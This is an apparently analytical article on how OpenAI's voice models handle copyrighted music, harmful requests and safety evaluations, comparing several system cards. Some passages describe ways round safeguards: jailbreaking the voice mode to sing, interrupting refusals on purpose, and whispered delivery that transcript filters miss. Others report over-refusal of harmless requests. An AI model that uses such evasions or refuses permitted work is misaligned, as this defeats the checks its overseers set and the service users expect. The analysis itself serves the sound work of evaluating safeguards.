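They also consider the objection that training a model to refuse is simpler. That is true, and such training may be hard to avoid for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since a user can move from a recipe to a pronunciation lesson in the same conversation. But their own experiments show that relying on it alone is a weak safeguard. For a product with one narrow job, withholding the sound of the voice is stronger, because the model can't reveal information it never received, however a user words the request.

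## Blocking copyrighted audio, music and singing

GPT-4o's training data includes audio, and a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data. A text chatbot might reproduce a song's lyrics, but GPT-4o could in principle also reproduce the tune or something close to the original recording. A songwriter or publisher usually holds the rights to the lyrics and melody, while a record label often owns the recording.

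OpenAI tested GPT-4o's capacity to repeat its training data and had its red teamers look into copyright. The system card lists four measures:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio.
- It updated "certain text-based filters" to work on spoken conversations.
- It built filters to detect and block output that contains music.
- For the limited alpha of Advanced Voice Mode, it instructed the model not to sing at all.

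The card gives no score for any of them. It lists copyrighted content among the risks whose safeguards are "nascent or still in development", along with conspiracy theories and non-native accents in foreign languages. OpenAI's web page introducing the card makes the work sound more complete. It lists copyrighted content among the risks OpenAI "evaluated", alongside speaker identification and unauthorised voices, for which OpenAI did publish results.

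### What each measure can catch

A user might ask GPT-4o to recite the words of a recent hit without singing them, to hum the hit's melody, or to sing a new song about the user's cat. The recital and the humming would copy somebody's work, but the cat song normally wouldn't. OpenAI has not published how its measures work, so the table shows what each measure could do, given what it seems to examine.

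| Measure | What it examines | Reciting the hit | Humming the hit | Singing about the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The whole conversation | Should refuse | Should refuse | Should sing |
| Text filter | A transcript | Can block it | Has no words to check | Lets it through |
| Music filter | The generated sound | Lets it through | Can block it | Blocks it too |
| Instruction not to sing | Nothing, since it only guides the model | Doesn't apply | Unclear | Forbids it |

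Only the training could produce the right response to all three requests, because the model can use a song's title, words and sound. But it has no register of copyright owners, so it can only rely on what it has learned about well-known songs. Whether a song is still under copyright can depend on when its writers died and which country's law applies, and a melody doesn't reveal either. If the pirate captain in a bedtime story sings a shanty, it might be a traditional one that anybody may sing or a modern imitation that someone owns.

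Training a model to refuse requests also does little to prevent copying that nobody requested. A user who asks for "a love song about being out of breath" hasn't asked for copyrighted material. If GPT-4o starts reproducing an existing song, it would have to recognise the song partway through its answer and stop.

OpenAI doesn't say which text filters it adapted. They presumably run on transcripts, and one could compare the model's words with a collection of known lyrics. Such a filter would catch a recited hit song but miss a hummed melody and probably translated lyrics.

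Transcription errors would weaken it too. A filter that looks for eight words in a row from a known lyric would catch a 12-word line about 80 percent of the time if the transcriber got 5 percent of words wrong at random. With 20 percent wrong, which is conceivable for singing because singers stretch vowels and change the stress, the filter would catch the line only 30 percent of the time. It would still catch 84 percent of 40-word verses, since a longer passage gives it more chances to find a match. Such a filter is therefore much better at stopping a whole song than a single line, and stopping whole songs is probably more important.

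The music filter, by contrast, can stop the hummed melody but would presumably miss the recited words, because they sound like ordinary speech. Rap and chanting fall somewhere in between.

OpenAI says that this filter detects music, which is easier than recognising a particular piece. A detector can listen for held notes, a steady beat or instruments. To recognise a piece, a program would have to compare the sound with a library of existing music. The common method, audio fingerprinting, matches a specific recording and would probably miss the same tune hummed in one of ChatGPT's preset voices. A filter that only detects music avoids this problem, but it blocks the cat song as readily as the hit. (If GPT-4o imitated the singer as well as the song, the separate classifier that checks its voice should react.)

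### A ban on singing

OpenAI instructed the model not to sing. The ban worked as a product restriction, removing singing from Advanced Voice Mode, and required no judgement about copyright. A model that always followed it would refuse to sing any song, whether or not the song was protected. A refusal to sing a Beatles song was therefore no evidence that the model had identified the song as protected.

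Banning singing was reasonable for a first release, since few people need a chatbot to sing and a mistake could have led to a lawsuit. But the ban only worked if the model followed it, and early users soon got around it. Digital Trends' *All the wild things people are doing with ChatGPT’s new Voice Mode* includes a birthday rap and beatboxing from the first days of the alpha. Another report from that week, *Openai chatgpt advanced voice mode demo accents language*, describes videos of the voice mode singing a blues version of "Happy Birthday" and imitating frogs and cats singing the same tune.

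The music filter should have blocked at least the blues version, if it was running. Both reports predate the system card by about a week, so OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards in between. Users tend to post the attempts that work, so the clips can't show how often the model refused.

OpenAI described the instruction as a measure for the alpha, but the ban continued after the wider release in September 2024. According to an OpenAI FAQ quoted in a review from that period, *ChatGPT Advanced Voice is great but I feel cheated*, new filters and other measures prevent "musical content, including singing", out of respect for creators' rights. The reviewer couldn't get the voice mode to sing "Happy Birthday" and suggested that OpenAI could at least have allowed public-domain songs.

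In Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, the voice mode refused requests for a lullaby, opera and a rhyme, answering the lullaby request with "I can't sing or hum". It had sung in OpenAI's demonstration that May.

Those spoken refusals fit the request, so they more likely came from the model itself, through its training or an instruction, than from a music filter. A music filter acts on sound that the model has already generated, so it would normally cut a song off after it began. The mention of humming suggests that the rule had been extended beyond singing, or that the model interpreted it broadly.

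The ban did not always work. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice just dropped* reports that OpenAI had put guardrails on humming and music, "but sometimes it does it anyway". In October 2024, Willison wrote in *ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent* that the voice mode might refuse to sing unless the user jailbroke it, which means using a cleverly worded prompt to get past its safeguards. None of these writers ran a systematic test, but their accounts agree that a plain request usually failed and that the voice mode could still sing.

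The ban also affected people who owned the material. The reviewer who felt cheated had hoped the voice mode would sing their own lyrics while they worked on tunes in Udio, an AI music generator. Copyright is no reason to refuse that. ChatGPT can't easily verify who wrote a set of lyrics, but it could compare them with known songs and sing them if they don't match, which would at least let most amateur songwriters hear their lyrics sung.

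### The result that never came

In the card, OpenAI said it intended to "track the effectiveness of these mitigations and refine them over time". It doesn't appear to have published any measurements of the mitigations since.

Time.Graphics' *Updates to Advanced Voice Mode for paid users* (2025) reproduces a release note from 7 June 2025, ten months after the system card, in which OpenAI says that the voice mode still sometimes produced unintended sounds resembling "background music". OpenAI may have relaxed the music filter by then, or the sounds may have been too short or faint to trigger it. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened, and nothing in the note suggests that the sounds copied existing music.

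As with speaker identification, a useful result would need separate scores for protected and free material. OpenAI would also have to report recited, sung and hummed versions separately, since different safeguards deal with each. While singing was banned, the score for free sung material would have been close to zero by design.

It is unclear what rule applies now. As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Voice doesn't mention music or singing. The system card for GPT-Live doesn't mention music, singing or copyright. OpenAI's list of subjects covered by GPT-Live's red teamers includes impersonation, scams and speaker identification, but not copyright, which was on the GPT-4o list. The newer list gives examples and may be incomplete.

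The ban may still apply despite this silence. OpenAI says it designed GPT-Live's system-level safeguards to be comparable to those for its text models, so any filter that catches lyrics in typed answers may well run on spoken ones too. But a text model doesn't need a music filter, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it still uses the one it built for GPT-4o, so users can only find out whether ChatGPT will sing by asking it to.

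### A narrower rule for Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora 2 generated video with matching sound, but the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions neither music nor copyright. It describes filters that scan video frames, scene descriptions and transcripts of the audio, though a transcript wouldn't reveal a copied melody. It gives scores in six categories, such as violence and self-harm, none of which covers music. In tests with thousands of adversarial prompts, the filters blocked between 95.1 and 99.7 percent of the unsafe output, depending on the category, and let through between 94.6 and 99.1 percent of the harmless output.

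In a companion post, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI says that Sora blocks attempts to generate music that imitates living artists or existing works, and that it honours takedown requests from creators. OpenAI concedes that "perfect protections are difficult" with audio.

This rule allowed original music, so it would have permitted the cat song. But Sora had to distinguish original songs from imitations, which was unnecessary under the ban in Advanced Voice Mode. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, so the rule against imitating living artists arguably went further than copyright law.

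OpenAI says its systems would "detect and stop such prompts", which suggests that they mainly checked what the user typed. Such a check would catch a request for a song in the style of a named singer, but it would miss a request for "a sad piano ballad" that happened to produce an existing tune. The only remedy OpenAI describes for that case is a takedown request. OpenAI published no score for this rule either. It closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

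### Song lyrics in a German court

A case in Munich has tested OpenAI's handling of lyrics, though only in text. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the songs include "Atemlos", a hit for Helene Fischer, and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions.

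On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely agreed with GEMA and upheld its claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The ruling gives some evidence about the first of the four measures. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted content, "consistent with our broader practices". According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form users could extract. If simple questions were enough to get the lyrics of well-known songs, the refusal training had clear gaps. However, GEMA chose the songs and had every reason to pick ones that worked, so we can't tell from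 the case how often GPT-4o would refuse.

The court also held that memorising the lyrics was itself a form of copying. None of OpenAI's measures on copyrighted audio address this, because they only affect what the model says or sings. Even a filter that kept the words of "Atemlos" from every user would leave them in the model's weights. The court therefore ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

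To deal with stored copies, OpenAI would have to keep the songs out of training or pay for them. When artists opted their images out, OpenAI made digital fingerprints of the images and used these to remove every copy from GPT-4o's training data, but the GPT-4o card describes no equivalent for music. GEMA prefers payment and says the court made clear that OpenAI should have acquired the rights both to train ChatGPT and to run it.

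The Munich judgment didn't deal with speech. A court that accepted its reasoning would probably treat reciting the lyrics of "Atemlos" aloud the same way as typing them, because the words are the same. Humming the tune or imitating Fischer's recording would raise questions about other rights, which the Munich court didn't need to consider.

GEMA has separately sued Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, over compositions, and a ruling in that case could address melodies more fully. The Suno case was still pending before the same chamber when the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, wrote about the OpenAI judgment. The Observatory stressed that that judgment covered only the nine lyrics and wasn't final. By September 2026, the OpenAI case was on appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

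## Whether refusals learned in text carried over to speech

ChatGPT can say aloud the same things it can type, including song lyrics and instructions for breaking into a car. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests in writing and needed to know whether the model would also refuse them in speech. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI reports that the training meant to make written answers safer "successfully carried over to audio output". The company still added filters that check a transcript of what the user and the model say.

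### How a written refusal could work on speech

OpenAI doesn't explain why the refusals transferred. The likely reason is that GPT-4o handles text and sound with the same network, so a change to its weights can affect both. Transfer might happen roughly like this:

1. During pre-training, the network learns that a sentence means much the same thing written or spoken, so both forms produce similar activity inside it.
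2. Post-training on text adjusts the weights so that the activity typical of a harmful request leads to a refusal.
3. A user says the same request aloud. The activity is similar enough to lead to a refusal again.

On this account, refusals should transfer best to clear speech whose harm lies in the words. They should transfer less well when noise makes a spoken sentence less like the written one, and they can't transfer to a harm that has no written equivalent. Consistent with this, OpenAI created new training for voice copying and speaker identification, where text training had little to transfer, and relied mainly on its existing text training for disallowed content.

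Gaps in the text training should carry over too, since a model that never learned to refuse something in writing has no refusal to transfer to speech. Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories, which OpenAI describes as a known issue for its text models.

GPT-4o improved on an earlier model in 21 of 22 written medical tests, but OpenAI said it would take further work to find out whether those results hold in speech.

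### The scores from 2024

OpenAI tested the refusals by converting its text safety tests to speech. The main part of the card has one set of results, and an appendix has another. The appendix scores below are for what OpenAI calls the new model.

| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, main results | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Safe answers, appendix | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| No over-refusal, main results | 0.81 | 0.82 |
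| No over-refusal, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the main results, 7 percent of the spoken answers were unsafe, compared with 5 percent of the written ones. That is 40 percent more, but the difference could be due to chance. If OpenAI had used 1,000 independent prompts for speech and 1,000 for text, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to four percentage points.

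In the appendix, speech was slightly safer than text. The gap is small in both sets of results, at most two percentage points either way, but about one spoken answer in 14 was unsafe in the main results and almost none were in the appendix. OpenAI doesn't explain this difference, which may come from different prompts or different versions of the model. Its claim that speech was about as safe as text therefore has better support than any one figure for how safe either was.

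In the main results, GPT-4o also refused nearly one in five of the harmless requests, whether written or spoken. OpenAI attaches the same footnote to this row of the table as it does to its voice classifier, about disconnecting more conversations than necessary. So the voice classifier was probably not the only cause of disconnected conversations.

OpenAI credits the text training for GPT-4o's spoken refusals, but it also post-trained the model on audio, which directly taught it to refuse some requests, such as those to identify speakers. Practice refusing those requests aloud may have made it better at refusing others, so similar scores in text and speech don't establish where the spoken refusals came from. To isolate the effect of the text training, OpenAI would have to remove every refusal from the audio training and run the test again.

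Because OpenAI scored transcripts, an acceptable answer in a menacing or sexual tone would also have counted as safe.

### Two filters that work from a transcript

OpenAI's general filter runs its existing text moderation classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's answer. In a summary of its safeguards, OpenAI says the filter blocks output for "certain high-severity categories", which it doesn't name. Elsewhere in the card, it says the filter blocks an answer if either transcript contains potentially harmful language. The narrower description seems more likely to be accurate, because a filter that blocked anything potentially harmful would interrupt many conversations about history or the news.

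The second filter covers erotic and violent speech, which OpenAI restricted because it "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same material in writing. It uses the same moderation model but checks only the user's side of the conversation. OpenAI gives no score for this filter and lists no training specific to this risk.

There are again two descriptions of the filter. In one, it blocks the answer if the prompt contains erotic or violent language. In the other, it checks whether the prompt requests erotic or violent content. The difference would matter to a woman who describes an assault and asks what she should tell the police. The first kind of filter would cut off the answer because her account contains violent language, even though she isn't requesting violent content.

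A filter that checks the user's request can act before the user hears anything, but it doesn't work if the request gives no hint of what is coming. For example, a user who has been inventing a romance with ChatGPT might say, "Go on, what happens next?" That sentence contains nothing for the filter to flag. If the next scene is explicit, only the model's own training or the general filter can stop it, and the general filter may act only on the most serious material.

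OpenAI says checks on a GPT-Live conversation can trigger responses other than blocking an answer, such as showing support resources as text. For someone talking about suicide, that is much better than silence.

### What a transcript can't carry

Both filters would pass speech that is sexual only in its delivery. For example, a user could ask ChatGPT to read out the ingredients on a shampoo bottle, then to read them more slowly, and then to whisper them. The result could sound seductive, even though neither the requests nor the ingredients are sexual as text.

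The filter can also make the opposite mistake and block something harmless. "I'll kill him if he's left the gate open again" reads as a threat, but anyone who heard the speaker laughing would know it was a joke. GPT-4o can take the laugh into account. The filter can't, so it can block the answer even when the model has interpreted the remark correctly.

A transcript also omits the speaker's age. A request for romantic role-play looks the same in text whether it comes from an adult or a 12-year-old, although ChatGPT should respond very differently to them. OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-Live tested what OpenAI calls "child-coded voice", so by 2026 the company was treating this as a separate risk. A filter for it would have to analyze the audio or get the user's age from another source, such as the account.

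Some of the red teamers who got GPT-4o to spread misinformation worried that the false claims would be more persuasive in speech, especially if someone told the model to speak with emotion or emphasis. In a persuasion study of people in American states without close Senate races, OpenAI found that GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips made by people, and that conversations with the model had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8 percent for the AI conversations and −0.72 percent for the AI clips.

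These results are reassuring about GPT-4o's voice in general, but they don't resolve the red teamers' concern, because OpenAI compared the model with people. OpenAI would have had to compare an emphatic reading with a flat one, or a spoken claim with a written one, to find out how much the delivery added.

OpenAI built audio filters for two other purposes, checking the model's voice and detecting music. A sexual or threatening tone is harder to define. The voice classifier can compare the output with a sample of the right voice, but there is no reference recording of an acceptable tone. People would also disagree about which tones to block. Still, a filter that caught only the most obvious cases would catch some that neither transcript filter can, even when the words are harmless.

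### Accents, noise and interruptions

GPT-4o's refusals didn't differ between OpenAI's system voices and the 27 sampled human voices speaking English. On four tests of knowledge and common sense in the same comparison, OpenAI says the model did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the human voices. These results also matter for safety because a model that misunderstands a request can't reliably refuse it.

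Voice Engine read the same prompts in every voice, so the test varied only how the words sounded. The finding therefore doesn't cover differences in vocabulary and grammar between dialects, and a model might miss a harmful request made in local slang.

OpenAI's result makes a large bias against one of these accents unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one. With 200 prompts for each voice and about 93 percent of answers safe, the scores for two voices could easily differ by five points through chance alone, so a real gap of two or three points would be almost impossible to detect.

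OpenAI was still working on accents in October 2026 and said GPT-Live-1.1 would understand them better. According to Exame, the material OpenAI supplied included no accuracy figures for Brazilian Portuguese, even though Brazil is one of the five largest markets for voice and dictation in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's anecdotal evidence suggests that GPT-4o had more trouble with noise, echoes and interruptions than with accents. OpenAI listed this weakness among the problems for which its safeguards were still immature.

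Noise is a particular problem because it can weaken both the model's refusals and the filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives an unsafe answer to 5 in every 100 harmful requests and the filter misses one in ten of those answers. Then 0.5 unsafe answers per 100 requests reach the user. Now suppose a television in the background makes the requests harder to recognize, so the model gives 10 unsafe answers, and transcription errors cause the filter to miss three in ten. Three unsafe answers then reach the user, six times as many as before, although the model's own error rate only doubled.

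Interruptions probably work differently, because a user who cuts in halfway through a refusal leaves the model to continue from a broken-off sentence. Its training probably gave it as little practice at that as at recovering from a slip into the wrong voice. A user could also interrupt on purpose whenever the model starts to object.

GPT-Live listens while it speaks, so interruptions are an ordinary part of using it. Its red teamers tried distorted audio, and OpenAI says follow-up rounds confirmed that its fixes for the problems they found were robust. OpenAI doesn't give separate results for noise, echo or interruptions. Researchers outside OpenAI have also used speech to get past voice models' refusals, including GPT-4o's.

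### Harder tests for GPT-Live

OpenAI designed its safety tests for GPT-Live around the way people use voice, with two sets of prompts. The first came from real conversations that users had agreed to share, with personal information removed. OpenAI generated the second from its safety policies to target difficult and rare cases, then converted it to speech. It also gave both sets to the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. In the table, which uses OpenAI's figures, a higher score means safer answers.

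| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
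| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On real users' prompts, unsafe answers fell most for illicit behaviour, from 26 to 3 percent. A drop that large would be statistically significant even with 30 prompts. GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model that became the default for free users, improved even more in this category, with its score rising from 0.60 to 0.94. It still scored lower than GPT-Live-1 on mental health, at 0.84 on real users' prompts and 0.81 on synthetic ones.

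Part of GPT-Live's advantage may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI built the first set around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was "not yet giving ideal responses". If two equally safe models each failed on a different 5 of the same 100 prompts, a test made up of the first model's five failures would give the first model a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.0. OpenAI's test was much less extreme, since Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.96 on two of the categories, but it was also biased against Advanced Voice Mode.

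This problem should affect the synthetic prompts less. OpenAI aimed them at subjects where it expected its existing models to do badly, but apparently didn't pick out individual failures. GPT-Live-1 scored higher than Advanced Voice Mode in all eight categories, including by 34 points on illicit behaviour. Selection alone probably can't explain these gains.

GPT-Live may also have benefited from delegation, which lets it pass harder questions to one of OpenAI's other models. Those models have their own safety training, and OpenAI tested GPT-Live with delegation switched on. If a user asked for help with a complicated fraud, the refusal might have come from GPT-5.5, in which case it didn't depend on training carrying over from text to speech. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the test prompts GPT-Live passed on.

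It is also unclear how much of the first test took place in speech. OpenAI says that it first transcribed the users' audio, then generated the model's response and evaluated it. The models may therefore have received only the transcripts. If so, the test included real people's words but not their accents, tone or background noise. OpenAI does say that it used speech as input for the synthetic prompts.

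### Why the 2026 scores don't contradict those of 2024

GPT-4o gave safe spoken answers 93 percent of the time in the main results from 2024. Two years later, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.74 on illicit behaviour with real users' prompts. Almost everything about the tests had changed, so the lower score doesn't mean that the voice mode became less safe.

| | GPT-4o card, 2024 | GPT-Live card, 2026 |
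|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Existing text safety tests, read aloud | Hard cases aimed at known weaknesses |
| Model behind Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-4o as of August 2024 | Later versions |
| Safety score | One for all disallowed content | One for each category |
| Same test in text | Yes | No |

The choice of prompts can easily change a score by this much. In a single 2026 card, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.90 on mental health with one set of prompts and 0.57 with the other.

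None of the 2026 scores measures how often people get an unsafe answer, as OpenAI warns. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that its hardest tests of this kind are close to a "worst case". They typically use very long conversations in which earlier models have already behaved badly. A model that scores 0.74 on hard cases could still fail very rarely in everyday use.

The new figures also don't show whether OpenAI was right about transfer. Advanced Voice Mode answered 37 percent of the synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour unsafely, but OpenAI published no text scores for these prompts. If its text models of the time did equally badly on them, the refusals transferred well but the training behind them was too weak. If the text models got nearly all of them right, much of the training didn't carry over to speech.

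OpenAI says GPT-Live's strong results on synthetic tests suggest that its safety training transfers to clear, deliberately constructed risks, but warns that this may not hold in real use. Real users give more ambiguous context, talk for longer and sometimes keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. OpenAI also says that failures on real users' prompts can be subtler and less severe.

### Emotional reliance and the step back in GPT-Live-1.1

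On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did 19 points better than Advanced Voice Mode on the synthetic prompts but six points worse on those from real users. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says its test for this category checks for disallowed content related to "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". The voice test presumably applied a similar standard.

Refusals are less useful for emotional dependence than for requests for help with car theft. If a lonely user says that ChatGPT is their only friend, the model should keep talking and be kind, without encouraging dependence. OpenAI saw hints of attachment in early testing of GPT-4o, when people said things to the model such as "This is our last day together." It thought a human-like voice could make attachment more likely, but in 2024 it had no score for this risk and promised only further study.

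OpenAI calls the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 "slight" and says it isn't statistically significant. It says the same of a drop from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content in GPT-Live-1 mini. But a real decline can fail to reach significance, especially in a small test. Under the usual calculation, a fall of six points would have been significant with more than about 270 prompts per model, or about 390 allowing for rounding, so OpenAI probably used fewer. With 200 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 13 points worse to one point better. The lower score is also harder to dismiss because the choice of prompts should have favoured GPT-Live-1.

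The next version did worse again in this category. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI began replacing GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version in ChatGPT with GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the update. The technology site kv.by reports that the new models generally matched their predecessors on safety but got worse on mental health, emotional reliance, violence, and what the site calls content of a delicate nature, probably meaning sexual content. OpenAI said it would look into the causes and try to improve the results in later releases.

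Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, drawing on an analysis by i-SCOOP, reports that these declines were significant, unlike those in July. Neither outlet gives the scores, so the drops could range from a few points to a serious failure. Still, a second decline on emotional reliance makes it less likely that the first was due to chance.

OpenAI also tested whether the new models, without the safeguards used in the public versions, would admit their own mistakes. On programming tasks, kv.by reports, GPT-Live-1.1 admitted a problem more often than its predecessor, while Quip did slightly worse than the model it replaced. When OpenAI cut off internet access, the results reversed, with Quip improving and the larger GPT-Live-1.1 getting worse.

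The version of GPT-Live-1.1 that OpenAI released to developers on 19 November seems to have done better than the one in ChatGPT. Diario TI says that the developer version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, but it also describes the developer and ChatGPT versions as the same model and doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have trained the two versions slightly differently or tested them on different prompts.

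## How the move to speech changed what OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI had published safety accounts of new abilities before GPT-4o could speak. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Its blog post *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) covers Voice Engine, the speech generator that OpenAI also used to test GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, the company disclosed more about individual safeguards than before, but less about how it trained the model. Its 2026 system card for GPT-Live has harder tests of harmful content but almost no results on risks specific to voices.

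### Four documents compared

| | GPT-4V card, September 2023 | Voice Engine post, March 2024 | GPT-4o card, August 2024 | GPT-Live card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Next-word prediction, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | Not described | Post-training on ideal completions, with no algorithm named | "The same infrastructure" as for OpenAI's flagship models |
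| Training data | Text and images from the internet and licensed sources | Not described | Web pages, code, maths, images, audio and video, up to October 2023 | Public, partner, user and trainer data |
| Safeguards | Refusals about people in images, and a filter for text inside images | Consent, disclosure, watermarking and monitoring | At least one for each of six risks | Checks on both sides of the conversation, for unsafe content in general |
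| Scores | Refusals to identify people, make ungrounded inferences or give illicit advice | None | Voice classifier, speaker identification, traits and disallowed content | Eight categories of harmful content |
| Tests with filters off | Apparently, for some refusal scores | None | None reported for speech | Red teaming, described only in words |
| Admitted weaknesses | Medical and chemical errors, missed hate symbols, sensitivity to the order of images | Potential for impersonation | Unprompted voice imitation, noise, interruptions, over-refusal | Slightly lower scores in two categories |

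The Voice Engine post describes a trial with a few partners and isn't a system card, so readers would not expect a full set of test results. But OpenAI had already put Voice Engine into a mass product. Voice Engine generated ChatGPT's first voices, which launched on 25 September 2023, the date of the GPT-4V card. OpenAI published the Voice Engine post six months later.

### Rules that began with photographs

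Two of the rules for GPT-4o's voice began as rules about images. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, because its training data included many pictures of them, but not people with few pictures online. The image feature had stopped describing people, and the faces in the images were blurred.

For the wider release, OpenAI relied on training GPT-4V to refuse requests for a person's identity, for sensitive traits such as age and race, and for ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image and text don't support. One of OpenAI's examples of a request for an ungrounded inference is "what job does she have?"

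| Question about a person | GPT-4V, from an image | GPT-4o, from a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Refuse | Refuse, unless the words identify the speaker |
| Are these two the same person? | Refuse | Not stated |
| How old are they? | Refuse | Not stated |
| What race are they? | Refuse, as a sensitive trait | Refuse, as an ungrounded inference |
| What is their job? | Refuse | Refuse |
| What accent do they have? | Not applicable | Answer with a hedge |

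The biggest change is that GPT-4o may answer some questions about sensitive traits. OpenAI had called GPT-4V's refusals "a conservative approach" and hoped the model could later answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. Allowing GPT-4o to make a hedged guess about a speaker's accent is a step in that direction.

The image rule also explicitly covers requests to match two people, which OpenAI doesn't mention for voices. If OpenAI applied that rule to voices in GPT-4o without saying so, that would explain why the model refused most same-speaker comparisons in one independent test.

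OpenAI reports that GPT-4V refused to identify people in images more than 98 percent of the time and that the accuracy of its identifications fell to 0 percent, meaning that it didn't name the right person even when it failed to refuse. GPT-4o's score for refusing to name a speaker was also 0.98, but the tests used different material, so the similarity means little. OpenAI gives no accuracy figure for GPT-4o, so the names it gave when it should have refused may have been mostly correct or mostly invented. The difference matters because a correct name exposes a stranger and an invented one may cast suspicion on somebody else.

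OpenAI also disclosed more about how it tested the image model than about how it tested speech. It named the public collections of celebrity photographs it used and a set of pictures of members of Congress, and said it used photographs of employees to represent private individuals. It published charts of how well GPT-4V could match faces and recognise famous people. For speech, OpenAI published how often GPT-4o refused to recognise a voice but not how well it could recognise one, so the researchers at Princeton had to measure that themselves.

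### How OpenAI described its image training

In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI explains how it made some of its safety training examples. To teach the model to refuse illicit requests that mix words and pictures, it started with harmful questions from its text training:

1. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each question.
2. OpenAI replaced each phrase with an image from the web, such as a picture of a knife for the word "kill".
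3. People reviewed the results and removed the poor ones.
4. OpenAI added various system messages, so that the model would learn to refuse under different instructions.

For ungrounded inference, OpenAI used examples from its red teamers, and people reviewed these examples too. If a user uploads a photo and asks what the person's personality type is, the desired response is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice and 100 percent of requests for ungrounded inference.

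OpenAI says these results come from evaluations "after post-training" and presents them before its system-level safeguards. The results therefore seem to measure the trained model without its filters, and OpenAI never clearly tested GPT-4o's speech that way. They don't show how much the new examples contributed, because OpenAI gives no refusal rates from before that training.

It does give before-and-after figures for the style of the refusals, which is less important. When only short refusals counted as correct, the share of correct responses rose from 7.5 to 50 percent for ungrounded inference and from 44.4 to 72.2 percent for illicit advice.

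The GPT-4V scores also leave out how often the model refused harmless requests. They measure only how often it refused requests it should refuse, so a model that turned down every question about a person would have scored 100 percent.

Such caution disadvantaged users who are blind or have low vision. OpenAI tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for them, and by September 2023 the test group had grown to 16,000 people. Many wanted descriptions of the people around them or of relatives in photographs. OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone, and asked whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration. The GPT-4o card does not similarly discuss deaf people, who may need a model to tell them who is speaking.

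Like GPT-4o's transcript moderation, one of the image model's filters converts a new kind of input to text. Someone could try to get around a text filter by uploading a screenshot of a harmful question. OpenAI therefore ran software that reads the words in an image and gave those words to its moderation system. This works better for a screenshot, where the harm is in the words, than for speech.

### Voice Engine and the list that OpenAI proposed

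OpenAI's Voice Engine can copy a voice from a 15-second recording. The company presented it on 29 March 2024, about six weeks before announcing GPT-4o, and had no date for a public release. Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, told TechCrunch that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have safeguards in place.

The trial shows why OpenAI didn't ban voice copying outright. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the voice sample from a video she had recorded for a school project.

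Most of the safeguards in the OpenAI post are conditions on partners. Partners had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They couldn't impersonate people without consent or a legal right, or let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the system, but it published no results for either, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the watermark can still be detected after a phone call or whether the monitoring ever found any violations.

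OpenAI also proposed two safeguards for any broad release of such technology. The service would confirm that speakers knew it was copying their voices, and a "no-go voice list" would block new voices that sounded too much like a prominent person's.

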